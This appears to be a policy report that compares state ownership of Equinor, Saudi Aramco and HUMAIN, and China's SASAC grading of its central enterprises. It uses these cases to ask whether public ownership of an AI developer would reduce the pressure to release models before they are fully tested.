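A minister has no authority over the company outside the general meeting of shareholders, according to the Norwegian Government's *How state ownership is exercised*. The meeting may legally instruct the board on a particular matter, but the government is cautious about doing so because an instruction makes it less clear who is responsible for the result, could make the state liable for it, and might lead directors to resign. The law also forbids a majority shareholder from giving itself an unreasonable advantage at the others' expense. An order to sell fuel below the market price could probably be challenged on that ground.

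The state's power over dividends is also limited, because shareholders cannot approve a higher dividend than the board proposes. This limit applies only because Equinor has private shareholders. In a limited company that the state owns outright, the minister can take a larger dividend than the board proposes. In May 2026 shareholders approved $0.39 a share for the last quarter of 2025, according to Equinor's *Annual general meeting 2026* (2026). They also approved the cancellation of shares that Equinor had bought back, along with some of the state's shares. For every 33 shares that Equinor buys from other investors, it redeems about 67 from the state, which keeps the state's stake at 67%.

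Equinor's shareholders elect members of a corporate assembly, which elects the shareholders' representatives on the board. A nomination committee, which normally includes a ministry employee, proposes candidates. Neither ministers nor officials who regularly handle matters important to the company may sit on the board. At Petrobras, by contrast, an official from the planning ministry chairs the board.

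The ministry also meets the company every quarter and may question its strategy. The government says its comments at these meetings are input, not orders. Outsiders cannot easily check this, so the system depends partly on ministers restraining themselves.

### The American expansion

Statoil's expansion in the United States is a good test of whether a patient state owner restrains growth. Hydraulic fracturing had made shale oil and gas profitable to extract, and Statoil was one of many companies that wanted to join the boom, according to the company history at Equinor Industriminne. It made its onshore acquisitions between 2008 and 2011. In 2011 it also set a goal of raising production by 30%, to more than 2.5 million barrels a day, by 2020.

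Equinor has invested about $40 billion in the United States since 2007 and spent over $10 billion on acquisitions, according to Argus Media. It expected oil to stay above $100 a barrel and did not test the deals against a lower price. Prices crashed in 2014. By the end of 2019 the US business had lost $21.5 billion, including $9.2 billion in write-downs on onshore assets. The total loss later rose to $25 billion, according to Equinor's annual report for 2020. At the state's current stake, its share of the $21.5 billion would be about $14 billion.

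The full story began to come out on 6 May 2020, when the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* started publishing articles based on secret internal reports. *Equinor-skandalen i USA* (Ånestad, Madsen and colleagues, 2021) describes the reports as evidence of uncontrolled spending and a lack of openness. In June the board commissioned a review led by Eli Moe-Helgesen, a partner at the accounting firm PwC. The reviewers conducted more than 120 interviews and read documents going back to 2005.

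Equinor (2020) reports the conclusion that Statoil had put growth ahead of value and control. The business grew faster than its support functions could handle, and serious problems developed in procurement, land management and the accounting of production revenue. Few senior leaders had onshore experience, and people in important roles changed too often. Head office did not match its oversight to the risks. In 2014, managers began a broad effort to fix the problems and reported on it regularly to the board, so the directors knew about the control problems years before the public did.

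This looks like the multitask problem arising without political pressure. Barrels per day are easy to count and investors follow them closely, but good procurement and accounting get little attention until they fail. The production target appears to have come from the company, and because state policy left strategy to the board, nobody in government had to approve it.

The losses count against the idea that a patient owner makes managers patient. The state could wait for its money, but Statoil's managers used that freedom to expand. A private company with the same price forecast might have bought the same assets, so the losses do not show that state ownership made Statoil reckless.

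The state responded cautiously. Two months after the review, parliament debated a more activist use of the stake. *Norway's parliament wants Equinor on a shorter leash* (Taraldsen, 2020) reports that Espen Barth Eide of the Labour Party saw "room for a more explicit form of corporate governance", mainly to promote sustainability, but that the centre-right government signalled it disagreed. Labour took office in 2021, and its 2022 white paper promised more active ownership. When a company enters a new region or line of business, the ministry now aims to find out whether the company can manage the added risk. Statoil's American venture closely fits that description, though the white paper does not mention it in that passage. The board would still make the decision, and the ministry would only ask questions.

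### Renewable targets and climate votes

According to the white paper, Equinor planned in 2022 to raise the share of its investment going to renewable energy and low-carbon projects from 4% in 2020 to 50% in 2030. It has since dropped that goal. It has also cut its 2030 target for renewable energy from 12–16 gigawatts to 10–12, according to *Equinor AGM 2026* (2026) by Equinor Out, a campaign against the company's oil expansion. The transition plan that Equinor put to shareholders in May 2025 combined lower investment in renewables with higher oil and gas production.

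The state voted for the plan and against a proposal from two Nordic investors and ACCR, an Australian shareholder group. The proposal asked the board to explain how higher production fitted the state's own expectation that Equinor act in line with the Paris climate agreement. ACCR's *Not stewardship but abdication* reports that 19% of the votes from other shareholders supported the proposal and 24% opposed the plan. In 2026 shareholders rejected all seven proposals from other investors. Greenpeace's proposal for targets in line with the Paris agreement won 16.8% of the non-state votes, according to Equinor Out.

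The state owns 67% of the shares, so it can defeat any proposal even if every other investor supports it. Its deference to the board can therefore decide the vote, and critics such as ACCR hold the government responsible for the result. They have a reasonable case on disclosure. The white paper commits the ministry to following up on whether companies' measures support the Paris goals, and the ministry could have asked the board for an explanation without telling it what to build.

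The government can reply that it acted as its policy requires. Under the white paper, ministers must pursue aims unrelated to the ownership goal by other means, such as taxes and regulation. When investors lobbied the government about Equinor's climate plans in 2023, the trade and industry minister cited the goal of the highest possible return, according to Offshore Engineer's *Investors Push Norwegian Gov't over Equinor Climate Planning*. In 2025, most of the other shareholders' votes matched the state's. The state behaved much like an ordinary large investor, and Equinor moved money back towards oil and gas without a minister ordering it to.

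### Are state oil companies slower?

Wolf (2008), in *Does Ownership Matter?*, compared national oil companies (oil and gas companies controlled by a state) with private ones. The data come from an annual ranking of the world's 50 largest oil and gas firms between 1987 and 2006, and contain 1,001 observations, each for one company in one year. Wolf controlled for differences such as size, oil prices and the mix between production and refining. The table compares a typical company wholly owned by a state outside OPEC (the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinates output) with a typical private company. The ranges reflect two ways of setting up the estimates.

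| Measure | State company compared with private company |
|---|---|
| Employees for the same assets | 23% to 71% more |
| Output from the same assets | 7% to 18% less |
| Output per employee | 17% to 32% less |
| Revenue per unit of output | 8% to 22% less |
| Return on assets | 7.9% against 9.9%, or 9.3% against 11.0% |

State companies also extract their oil more slowly. In Wolf's main estimate, full state ownership lowers the natural logarithm of annual production by 0.037 × ln(R), where R is reserves in millions of barrels. With reserves of 4,400 million barrels, a state company would produce about 27% less than a private one, or 218 million barrels a year (5.0% of reserves) compared with 297 million (6.8%). A state company in an OPEC country would extract 3.6% of its reserves a year.

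This is some of the better evidence that state owners are more patient, but the reason for the slower production is unclear. A government may be saving oil for later generations or supporting the price, or the company may be too badly run to produce faster. Some states also overstate their reserves, which makes production look slow relative to them. The efficiency figures are also hard to interpret, because Wolf could not fully control for the quality of the oilfields or for the companies' policy tasks. OPEC companies got more output from their assets than private firms did, probably because their fields are easier to exploit.

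Selling shares seems to help companies expand. Wolf also summarises his study with Michael Pollitt of 60 share offerings by 28 national oil companies. Over the seven years around the first sale, output rose by 40%, capital spending by 47%, and return on sales by 3.6 percentage points. A partial sale was largely enough for these gains, and many of them began before the sale. Those are good results for an oil company, but if an AI developer responded the same way, private investors could restore much of the pressure to ship that state ownership was meant to reduce.

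### Why other countries struggle to copy Norway

Many countries have copied Norway's division of roles. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"*, compared ten oil-producing countries that had organised the industry in very different ways. They found that a country could develop its oil successfully without separating the three roles. Separation worked where the state had capable institutions and real political competition. Where institutions were weak, it was often better to keep the roles together until the state had built up more expertise.

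The Natural Resource Governance Institute reached a similar conclusion from work by Heller and Marcel. Countries with little administrative capacity had more technical and economic success when they concentrated resources in the national oil company, and many attempts at separation were never firmly established. A new regulator with few experts has trouble checking a company that knows far more about the oilfields. But concentration can leave nobody able to hold the company to account.

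Even in Norway, the formal structure explains only part of the outcome. *Norway's Evolving Champion*, by Thurber and Istad, ranks Statoil among the state oil companies most like a private one but attributes its success to much more than a formula. Norway's political system was also strong enough to curb Statoil's excesses at a few key moments, according to PESD, the Stanford University programme behind the study. The study is part of a PESD project whose fifteen company case studies Victor, Hults and Thurber published as a book in 2012.

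A government with capable institutions could apply most of Norway's rules to an AI developer. It could keep officials off the board, bar dividends above the board's proposal and give regulation to a separate agency. A minister would then find it harder to demand a launch before an election. But a board told to earn the highest possible return would still want to keep up with its competitors, as Statoil's did during the shale boom. Any extra caution would have to come from the regulator, or from a safety goal that the state wrote into its ownership policy and was willing to enforce even if that reduced its dividends.

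## Saudi Aramco and HUMAIN: a state that depends on dividends and sets growth targets

Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, provides more than half of the Saudi government's revenue, so a smaller payment from Aramco usually means more government borrowing the same year. In Norway, a bad year at Equinor has little effect on public spending, because the government saves its oil income in a fund and spends only about what the fund expects to earn. The Saudi state also founded an AI company, HUMAIN, in 2025 and wants it to grow very fast. The case for public ownership of AI depends on the state being able to wait for its money, which might not be true of a state that relies on dividends or wants fast growth.

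### How Aramco pays the state

Aramco pays a royalty on the oil it produces, income tax on its profit, and dividends out of what remains. Since 2020 the royalty has been 15% of the first $70 of the price of a barrel, 45% of the next $30, and 80% of anything above $100. The royalty is about $10 a barrel at $69.20, the average price Aramco received in 2025, and about $30 at $108.10, the average for the second quarter of 2026 according to Argus Media. Income tax then takes roughly half of the profit.

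The Saudi government directly owns 81.5% of Aramco's shares. Another 16% belongs mostly to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the state's $900 billion fund, and its companies. The public owns about 2.5%. The state therefore bears nearly all of the cost of its own instructions to Aramco, whereas private investors bear most of the cost when the government gives up profit at Petrobras.

In 2025 Aramco paid $52.6 billion in income tax and zakat (an Islamic levy) and $37.2 billion in royalties, according to Aramco's *Annual Report 2025*. The government's direct share of the dividends was about $70 billion. These payments total roughly $160 billion, close to the $162 billion of oil revenue in the Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report Q4 of FY 2025*. The comparison is approximate because the company and the ministry use different accounting rules, but almost all of the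 state's oil revenue appears to come through Aramco.

| Year | Net income ($bn) | Capital spending ($bn) | Dividends paid ($bn) | Borrowings at year end ($bn) | Oil's share of state revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 121.3 | 42.2 | 97.8 | 77.4 | 62% |
| 2024 | 106.2 | 50.4 | 124.2 | 85.1 | 60% |
| 2025 | 93.4 | 50.8 | 85.5 | 97.0 | 55% |
| 2026 | 101.5 (nine months) | 50–55 (planned investment) | 87.6 | not yet known | 55% (first half) |

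The dividend figure for 2026 is the sum of four quarterly payments of about $21.9 billion each. Aramco announced the last of them in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco's Resilience Pays Off as Profit Rises to $31.2 Bn* (2026). The revenue share for the first half of 2026 combines first-quarter figures from the Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report Q1 of FY 2026* with second-quarter figures from Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Budget Records More than $90 Billion in Revenue in Second Quarter* (2026).

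The state used to depend on oil even more. Oil's share of revenue fell from 76% in the third quarter of 2022 to 57% a year later, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's shift from budget balancing to fiscal sustainability* (2023), while non-oil revenue grew by 53%. The decline in 2025 was less encouraging because it came from a one-fifth drop in oil revenue, while non-oil revenue rose by only 1%.

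### What gave way when profits fell

Aramco pays a base dividend and a performance-linked dividend, which it added in 2023. The board aims never to cut the base dividend and has raised it by about 4% in each of the last three years, although profit fell in all three. It intends to set the performance-linked dividend at 50–70% of the free cash flow left after the base dividend and certain investments.

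In 2024 Aramco expected the two parts together to total more than $124 billion, even though its profit for the first nine months had fallen to $83.9 billion from $94.5 billion a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Saudi oil giant Aramco posts third-quarter profits of $27.5 billion* (2024). Free cash flow for the full year was $85 billion, $39 billion less than the company paid shareholders. Aramco covered the difference largely by running down short-term investments, and it also borrowed more.

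Aramco could not keep paying out more than its free cash flow for long. After the base dividend, it had only about $4 billion of its 2024 free cash flow left, and its performance-linked dividend fell from $43 billion in 2024 to $0.9 billion in 2025. Based on its current stake, the government lost about $32 billion in dividends, nearly four-fifths of the $40 billion drop in its oil revenue.

The treasury then had to find the money elsewhere. It had budgeted for a $27 billion deficit in 2025 but ran one of $74 billion, and it borrowed the full amount. Public debt grew by a quarter in twelve months. The government cut its own capital spending by 12%, but total spending was still 8% over budget.

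Aramco was under less strain than the Saudi state. Its capital spending held steady at about $51 billion in 2025, and its dividends matched its free cash flow almost exactly. Borrowings rose by $12 billion, but cash and other liquid holdings rose too, so Aramco reported slightly lower net debt. Part of the cash came from investors who paid $11.1 billion for 49% of a subsidiary with rights to the Jafurah gas facilities. Aramco will make payments to lease those rights back, so the deal works much like a loan. Aramco still has little debt for its size, and the state's need for dividends has not yet forced it to cut investment.

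High oil prices in 2026 helped Aramco more than the treasury. The company's net income rose by 34.2% in the first nine months, while the government's oil revenue fell by 1.3%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026). One reason is that the base dividend rose by only 3.5%, and another is that profit is not always available as cash. In the first quarter, Aramco had to put $15.8 billion into working capital, such as inventory and unpaid customer bills, and its free cash flow of $18.6 billion did not cover a quarterly dividend (Aramco, 2026).

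The finance minister expects a deficit of about $65 billion for 2026, and the 2027 budget projects one of $51 billion, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Cuts to utility subsidies will offset a 31% rise in the state's financing costs in 2027, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026).

### Who pays for cheap fuel at home

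The Saudi government keeps many domestic fuel prices below world prices, and Aramco's concession requires it to meet domestic demand even if it has to import. In return, the state pays Aramco the difference between the regulated price and a reference price for each product. This compensation was $29.8 billion in 2025, down from $69.2 billion in 2022. Aramco attributes the latest fall to lower reference prices, higher regulated prices and lower sales at those regulated prices.

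Aramco's formula protects the company better than the Brazilian arrangement protects Petrobras. It covers the whole price gap without a new decree, whereas Petrobras had to absorb part of the gap itself in 2026. The formula also makes it harder for managers to blame cheap fuel for losses they caused themselves, the problem Tan and Lin describe.

The cost is harder to see in the state budget. Aramco can subtract what the state owes it from the taxes it owes the state, so the compensation lowers revenue and need not appear as spending. The budget's subsidy line for 2025 was only $9.6 billion, about a third of the compensation in Aramco's accounts. A jump in world prices also increases the compensation and reduces the tax payments, which may help explain the treasury's disappointing oil revenue in 2026.

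A government could use a similar formula to pay a state-owned AI developer for offering a service below the market price. It would be much harder to compensate the developer if a minister decided to skip three months of testing for an early release, because that testing has no reference price.

### Thirteen million barrels, ordered and cancelled

The Saudi government limits how much oil Aramco may produce and, as Aramco tells its investors, can change the limit "in its sole discretion". It also sets the company's maximum sustainable capacity, the daily output that Aramco must be able to reach within three months and hold for a year. Much of this capacity normally stands idle. A private company would rarely pay for so many unused wells, but the state can use them to respond to a shortage or to threaten its competitors with a surge in supply.

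It made such a threat in March 2020, after talks with Russia on joint output cuts collapsed. Aramco said it would supply 12.3 million barrels a day in April. A day later it said the energy ministry had ordered it to raise capacity from 12 million to 13 million. The pandemic was already sharply reducing demand for oil, and other producers were cutting investment. Aramco reduced its spending that year too, but kept the new target and later set 2027 as the date for reaching it.

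On 30 January 2024, Aramco announced that the energy ministry had told it to keep its production capacity at 12 million barrels a day. The announcement gave no reason, but the energy minister later said the country was postponing the investment because of the energy transition. Saudi Arabia was then producing about 9 million barrels a day under its agreements with other exporters, which left around 3 million barrels of daily capacity unused. Aramco expected the decision to reduce its investment by about $40 billion between 2024 and 2028. Within months, Aramco suspended rigs and drilling contractors lost work.

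The state's need for cash may have contributed, since Aramco paid its record dividend in the same year. But even a government with a balanced budget would have struggled to justify another million barrels of idle capacity, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

Aramco continued several of the projects it had begun. The Marjan, Zuluf and Dammam projects together add 975,000 barrels a day, but they now offset declining output elsewhere and keep capacity at 12 million. Production at Zuluf, the largest of the three, had started by November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026).

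The expansion that the ministry cancelled would have added a million barrels a day of production capacity, but this would have done little to help Aramco in the war of 2026, when its main difficulty was exporting oil from the Gulf. Its pipeline to the Red Sea was already running at its maximum of 7 million barrels a day in the first quarter.

The cancellation is some of the best evidence so far that a state owner can slow a company down. The state ended an expansion worth tens of billions of dollars with one instruction, and no competitor or private investor could force the company to continue. This supports the prediction that public ownership could relieve the pressure to ship.

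However, the Saudi state had reasons for restraint that the owner of an AI developer would lack. Holding back oil raises the price of the oil the country sells, and it can sell the rest later. But an AI model loses much of its value if it is held back for a year while competitors improve theirs. A state that owned an AI developer would gain from a similar delay only if its rivals held back too, which is roughly what OPEC's members promise each other.

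### HUMAIN's targets

PIF launched HUMAIN in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The company builds data centres and develops Allam, an Arabic language model that began at the state's data and AI authority. Its other products include the chatbot Humain Chat, Horizon computers, and Humain One, a software system for businesses, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

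HUMAIN plans to have 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In early 2026, all the data centres in the kingdom had a combined capacity of 0.467 GW, about a quarter of the 2030 target. In 2025 interviews, the chief executive, Tareq Amin, also spoke of HUMAIN handling 6% or 7% of the world's AI computing work and becoming the third-largest provider, after the United States and China.

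Amin usually presents these figures, but it is unclear whether they came from management, PIF or the crown prince's office. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because management could hardly have adopted such targets against the state's wishes. The crown prince chairs both HUMAIN and PIF, and PIF set up the company to deliver its AI ambitions.

The targets are also partly commercial. HUMAIN wants foreign customers and a stock market listing, and it can sell computing capacity to companies with no interest in Saudi development plans. Other decisions serve national policy more directly. Amin plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the country. A purely financial investor would have little reason to reject a good company for not meeting these conditions.

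None of these figures measures how carefully HUMAIN tests a model before releasing it, which leaves the company exposed to the multitask problem. According to the public description of an early, small version of Allam, the model can give incorrect or biased answers, and developers should run their own safety evaluations. This advice is sensible, but it leaves part of the testing to customers and does not show how long HUMAIN tests its own products.

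The American government has some influence over HUMAIN because the company needs American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to HUMAIN on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. These requirements are mainly meant to stop the chips or their computing power from reaching China, and a company could fully meet them and still release its models without much testing.

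### Growth on less state money

Almost all of HUMAIN's early growth relied on state capital. PIF has since told its companies to reduce what Kurt Davis Jr, an adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, calls "their draw on the sovereign". Hancock reports that Amin is assembling a team to prepare a listing, and that Amin said in 2025 he wanted HUMAIN listed in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. The company has not announced a definite date or size for the listing.

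Davis expects a listing to bring permanent capital, audited accounts and cheaper debt. He also points out that a 2029 listing would expose HUMAIN to public investors during construction, with most of its spending still to come. Investors would then watch whether each data centre opened on time and attracted customers, much as they watch production at an oil company.

Meanwhile, HUMAIN is raising money from several other sources:

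- Aramco is acquiring a 49% stake by transferring some of its AI assets and contributing about $2.6 billion in cash, according to Xinhua. Aramco and PIF had signed a non-binding outline of the deal in October 2025.
- Infra, a state infrastructure fund, signed financing deals worth $667 million in November 2026, as reported in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).
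- HUMAIN hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for 250 megawatts (MW) of data centres, which could eventually grow to 1 GW, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026).

The first two sources are tied to the treasury. Infra belongs to the state, and Aramco's contribution comes from the same cash flow that funds its dividends. The $2.6 billion is about an eighth of one quarterly dividend, so the government can easily spare it in a good year. But PIF also receives dividends from Aramco, probably more than $13 billion in 2025, so a low oil price would weaken both of HUMAIN's main shareholders at once.

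Foreign money may also serve a diplomatic purpose. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside investors would help HUMAIN prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's, which lets the Emirati AI company buy advanced chips without a licence. If he is right, HUMAIN would be seeking private shareholders even with a Saudi budget surplus.

Construction has begun but is still far short of the targets. By September 2026 HUMAIN and its partner DataVolt had started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October HUMAIN invited bids for another 100 MW in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The same month it announced 84 MW of Nvidia computing, including 50 MW for an unnamed American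 customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Together with the 250 MW that HUMAIN wants outside investors to finance, these projects come to 534 MW, or 28% of the target for 2030. The total may count some capacity twice, but it also leaves out data centres that HUMAIN already runs. The Riyadh contract is worth an estimated $1 billion. At that rate, 1.9 GW would cost about $19 billion to build, probably not including most of the chips. HUMAIN says its timetable is on track despite the war with Iran.

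### How patient can a state owner be?

A soft budget constraint requires an owner that can afford to cover the losses. The Saudi state could easily do this when oil was expensive and PIF was looking for things to buy. It is less willing now that it borrows tens of billions of dollars every year. China Telecom's AI business can draw on an established phone company's revenue, but HUMAIN depends on a government whose income rises or falls by about $40 billion a year with every $10 change in the oil price. That estimate is from the Institute of International Finance, cited in ABC News' *Low energy prices sting Aramco profits and squeeze Saudi development plans*.

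Aramco and HUMAIN therefore face different kinds of revenue pressure. The government relies on Aramco's payments to fund public services, and when those payments are cut, it has to borrow or spend less. HUMAIN does not yet fund any of the budget, but it needs more capital than its owner wants to provide, so it has to attract customers and investors. Both pressures could exist without private shareholders. The state would still need Aramco's cash, and PIF could still ask HUMAIN to rely less on state money.

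The Saudi case is extreme. A large, diversified economy would not depend as heavily on an AI developer, at least at first. Suppose such a company provided 1% of a government's revenue, and delaying a new model by three months for testing reduced its payments for the year by a quarter. The government would lose 0.25% of its revenue, which it could cover without much trouble. If the company provided 55%, as oil does in Saudi Arabia, the same delay would cost the government nearly 14% of its revenue, and the finance minister would probably question whether all three months of testing were necessary.

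Governments can also become dependent gradually. If AI companies earned a large share of national income, their taxes and dividends could start to pay for pensions or schools, and officials would plan budgets around them. A citizen dividend from AI shares, which some people have proposed in the United States, would give voters a direct interest in those payments too. Norway limited this problem by putting its oil revenue in a fund before politicians could promise it to anyone. A government that owned an AI developer could do the same, but it would have to start while the dividends were still small enough to do without.

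## China's central enterprises: the state scorecard and the carmakers freed from profit targets

China's government grades the leaders of its largest state companies every year, so changes in the grading show fairly clearly what it wants from them. SASAC, which does the grading, oversaw companies with more than 95 trillion yuan in assets (about $14 trillion) at the end of 2025. In March 2024 it said it would stop judging the electric-car business of three carmakers on short-term profit, because profit targets were making them too slow. SASAC expected the carmakers to move faster without this pressure, whereas the case for public ownership of AI assumes that relief from commercial pressure would let a developer take more time.

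### How the grades affect pay and careers

SASAC assesses enterprise leaders every year and again at the end of a term, usually three years. The rules it issued in 2016 put leaders in one of four grades and capped the term bonus at 30% of the total annual pay they received during the term, according to Economic Information Daily's *央企负责人将面临分类考核*. A leader paid 700,000 yuan a year could receive a term bonus of at most 630,000 yuan after three years. Xinhua's *China renews evaluation methods for SOE leaders* (2019) reported that new rules that year kept both assessments.

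Most heads of the 111 central enterprises earned between 500,000 and 800,000 yuan before tax in 2015, according to Zhejiang Online (2017), which is little for people who run some of the world's largest companies. Pay followed results to some extent, since the chairmen of two struggling steelmakers received less than 500,000 yuan. But the consultancy EY finds in its *Three-dimensional framework for SOE compensation reform during the 15th Five-Year Plan period* that appraisals at state companies often have little effect on pay.

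Promotion probably matters more to these leaders, many of whom hold a rank in the state hierarchy and can move into government. *The Political Promotion for Quasi-Government Officers* (Yang, Wang and Nie, 2013) followed the careers of 189 leaders from 2008 to 2011. Faster revenue growth raised a leader's chance of promotion and lowered the chance of losing the job. Preserving and increasing the value of the state's capital, SASAC's main duty as an owner, had no significant positive effect. Leaders who wanted promotion in those years therefore apparently had more reason to pursue revenue growth than to increase the value of the state's capital. The data are old, though, and fast-growing companies may also have had better managers.

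Managers also have to think about punishment. A draft revision of the law on state-owned assets would bar managers from running state companies for five years if they break its rules, cause major losses and lose their jobs over it. For especially large losses the ban is for life. The text, in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国企业国有资产法(修订草案)* (2026), also protects managers whose decisions turn out badly, as long as they:

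- did not mean to harm the company and were not grossly negligent;
- gained nothing personally;
- informed themselves properly and had good reason to think the decision was in the company's best interest;
- followed the law and the company's own procedures.

This protection should make it safer for managers to back a risky new product, but they still have to trust that investigators will see an expensive failure as an honest one.

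China's legislature first considered the draft in April 2026. It revises 71 articles and adds 32, according to Xinhua's *Draft revision to Law on State-Owned Assets of Enterprises submitted for first* (2026). NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on the State-Owned Assets* lists the revision as pending, after a public consultation that ended on 29 May.

### What SASAC counts

SASAC's core financial measures go by the name "one profit, five ratios". The profit is total profit, and the ratios are:

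- return on equity;
- liabilities as a share of assets;
- research spending as a share of revenue;
- labour productivity, or value added per employee;
- the operating cash ratio, which is net cash from operations divided by revenue.

The cash ratio replaced the operating profit margin. EY explains that a company can report a profit on sales before it has collected the money, and the cash ratio exposes this.

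The targets can be demanding. According to Chen and Quan (2019), in *国资委五方面发力助推中央企业高质量发展*, a company reached the top tier in 2019 if its net profit grew by at least 7% or matched its best year, and it could earn bonus points for an ambitious target. The central enterprises as a group aimed to increase net profit by 9%, even though government-ordered cuts in mobile data and electricity prices were costing them more than 200 billion yuan. In Tan and Lin's account, a state that imposes a policy burden ends up covering the resulting loss. Here the state expected higher profits anyway, so the companies had to make up the money through growth or savings elsewhere.

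In January 2024 SASAC added "five values" to the scorecard: value added, functional value (how well a company serves its assigned purpose), economic value added (profit minus a charge for the capital a company uses), the share of revenue and value added from strategic emerging industries, and brand value. According to the research firm China Policy, SASAC's chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, insisted that a company's contribution to its strategic mission should take priority.

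The same month, SASAC said it would assess the listed central enterprises' stock market performance and give bonus points to companies that grew faster than the national economy, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Share prices had long been falling and a vice premier was calling for more support for listed companies, so a measure that looked like ordinary shareholder discipline also served a political goal. Liu (2025), in *国资央企市值管理步入价值创造新阶段*, describes share buybacks and purchases by controlling shareholders in the following year, and reports that SASAC kept market value among its priorities for 2026.

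SASAC also began to tailor the scorecard to each company. By 2025, firm-specific indicators made up 76% of the annual assessments, according to China Policy. This lets SASAC set different targets for a power grid and a carmaker, but it makes companies harder to compare. It also gives managers an advantage in negotiating their targets, because they usually know better than SASAC how difficult those targets are.

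### Deciding what each company is for

Even a tailored scorecard is a poor measure of State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network. The company must connect large amounts of renewable power, keep remote areas supplied and hold prices down, and none of this maximises returns. It has committed 4 trillion yuan to the grid for 2026–2030. The same problem affects CETC, a state electronics group that makes chips and sensors for defence, satellite navigation and 5G. Investment in these can take many years to pay off and can count against CETC on a profit-based scorecard, although the state created the company largely to make such investments. China Policy concludes that the current framework has no clear way to record such achievements.

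The 2016 rules tried to deal with this through a list of special items. If national security work, public services or investment in a strategic industry badly hurt a company's results, SASAC could take that into account. This protected the manager's grade but gave the company no money, unlike the net-cost compensation the OECD recommends. It also depended on SASAC's judgement after the fact.

Bai and Xu (2005), in *Incentives for CEOs with multitasks*, examined how having several tasks affects the incentives of chief executives at Chinese state companies. *The Multitask Theory of State Enterprise Reform*, by Bai, Lu and Tao, applies the multitask problem to China's gradual reforms, which included no privatisation until the mid-1990s, about 15 years after they began. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's logic, an owner that wants a company to protect jobs as well as make a profit can sensibly choose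 weak profit incentives.

But China Policy also warns that a looser system with weaker incentives could let bad managers present poor results as strategic necessity, while a stricter one could punish companies whose missions really do take a long time. Hu Chi, an analyst at SASAC's own research centre, says SASAC has made mistakes in both directions. Hu found that some public-interest companies had become too focused on profit and that some commercial ones still had too many non-business tasks.

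In 2026 SASAC began trying to define each company's purpose before grading it. At a press conference on 28 January, its head of enterprise reform, Lin Qingmiao, promised clearer roles, stronger evaluation of strategic missions and value-added accounting, as reported in China Securities Journal's *推动央企培育新兴支柱产业文件正在起草* (2026). By late March SASAC was drafting rules on the purpose of each central enterprise and planned to follow them with more detailed accounting rules, according to an Economic Observer report that China Policy summarises. The draft law would give this approach a firmer legal basis by sorting state companies into three classes.

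| Class | Main goal | What the state mainly assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | National security, a working economy and state strategy | How well the company performs its assigned tasks, plus business results |
| Public-interest | Public services and people's livelihoods | Quality and efficiency of services |
| Commercial | Return on capital and economic vitality | Business results |

Value-added accounting would measure the value of a company's output minus the inputs it buys, so it would count wages and taxes as well as profit. Suppose a company sells output worth 100 billion yuan, buys inputs for 60 billion and pays wages of 20 billion. Its value added is 40 billion, and it has 20 billion left before other costs. If it spends another 5 billion on workers it doesn't need, the amount left falls to 15 billion but value added stays at 40 billion. A value-added target would therefore remove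 some of the penalty for the overstaffing that politicians want in Shleifer and Vishny's model, although labour productivity would still fall.

The new accounting would not give State Grid credit for price cuts ordered by the government. If such a cut reduced the revenue of the company in the example by 5 billion yuan, its value added would fall by 5 billion, as would its profit. Customers would benefit from cheaper electricity, but the company's accounts would not include that benefit, so SASAC would still have to decide separately how much credit the company deserved.

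### Why profit targets slowed the carmakers

Zhang announced the change for the carmakers on 5 March 2024, during the annual session of China's parliament. FAW, Dongfeng and Changan were developing new energy vehicles, mainly battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, too slowly. Petrol cars were still profitable, while electric ones needed heavy investment at the start. "If we only consider the immediate profits, this might slow down companies' progress," Zhang said, as translated in iGDP's *New policy to boost the development of new energy vehicles*. SASAC would assess the electric business separately, on technology, market share and future prospects.

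A simplified example shows why a manager might hesitate. A carmaker has revenue of 100 billion yuan, profit of 5 billion, equity and liabilities of 50 billion each, and 50,000 employees. It spends 3 billion on research, adds 20 billion of value and takes in 8 billion of cash from operations. It then borrows 10 billion to start an electric-car unit with 10,000 employees. In its first year the unit sells cars for 10 billion, spends 2 billion on research, uses up 2 billion of cash, adds no value and loses 3 billion. Ignoring tax and the effect of the year's profit on the balance sheet, the company's scorecard changes as follows:

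| Measure | Petrol cars only | With the electric unit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | 5 billion yuan | 2 billion yuan | Worse |
| Return on equity | 10% | 4% | Worse |
| Liabilities as a share of assets | 50% | 54.5% | Worse |
| Research as a share of revenue | 3% | 4.5% | Better |
| Value added per employee | 400,000 yuan | 333,000 yuan | Worse |
| Operating cash ratio | 8% | 5.5% | Worse |

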